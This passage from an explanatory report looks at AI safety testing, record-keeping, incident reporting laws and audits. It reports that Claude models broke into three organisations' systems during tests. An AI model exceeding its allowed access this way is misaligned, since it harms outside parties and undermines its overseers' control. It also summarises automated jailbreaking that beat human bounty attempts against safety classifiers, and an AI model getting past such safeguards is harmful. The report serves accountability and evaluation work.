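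Published results often leave out fields an outsider would need. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all its bounty participants combined, and it recorded the goal as completed on October 6. Its automated system attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions that bounty participants had used between April and September. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

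This is a strong result, and it means Anthropic can test a new classifier thoroughly in two days. But Anthropic's short account doesn't give the number of attempts, the computing power, the grading method or the size of the wins. It also doesn't explain whether the system had learned from the bounty participants' attacks, which would make the comparison less impressive. The original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison used only the biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic made the judgement itself and plans to publish more detail.

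Missing fields in test records also make it hard to judge a claim that nothing else went wrong. After Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. The office of US Representative Casar (2026) sent a follow-up letter asking which period, models and kinds of test the review covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were only three incidents. A large number of reviewed runs is reassuring only if the runs include the kinds of test in which a model could have escaped.

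### Law in force, law to come and advice

As of December 2026, the laws that deal most directly with these tests apply to large AI developers, so they don't cover the online shop. Other laws, such as data protection laws, may apply to its model.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. They must also adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and to review it every year. These developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state,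 or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual audits from 2028.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter define points in a model's development at which they will run lighter tests, and they generally update their report on a leading model at least every six months. They must protect model weights against insiders and against outside attackers who don't work for a state, and report serious security breaches, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

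NIST's AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to evaluate their systems regularly but sets no interval. The UK's 2025 code of practice on AI cyber security says developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The European standards body ETSI based its own standard on the UK code. These documents are the most useful of the group for an ordinary deployer.

Anthropic's June framework is only a proposal. It would require the largest developers to publish a risk report every six months, certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework, and pay for regular independent evaluation. It also includes a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, which is already in SB 53.

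### Do audits reward paperwork?

Critics of audits complain that companies learn to produce good documents instead of safe systems. An auditor can easily confirm that a report exists and arrived on time, but it is much harder to confirm that the tests in it were any good. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with its own policy, and the policy limits that review to procedure. A reviewer could have confirmed that every document was in order while 50,000 contractors were using models without classifiers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report.

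Paperwork also takes time away from testing. The shop's two testers might spend an hour filling in their record, when they could have tried another ten attacks. A small company that has to produce many documents might run fewer tests.

Without records, Anthropic could not have investigated the contractor case. The faulty setting had turned off the usual logs, so Anthropic could look for misuse only because it still had the raw conversations. METR could compare Anthropic's summary with the evidence behind it, and so discovered that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer. Anthropic could correct its February rating publicly because it had published the original.

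In each of these cases, someone went back to the original evidence. The critics' complaint is fair when an audit only checks whether documents exist. A better auditor would pick a few past failures, trace each one to the release that caused it, repeat the attack on the current release, and try a prohibited request from an account the company hadn't chosen. A company with a weak system would have trouble passing such an audit even if its paperwork were good, and a company without records would have little to show the auditor.
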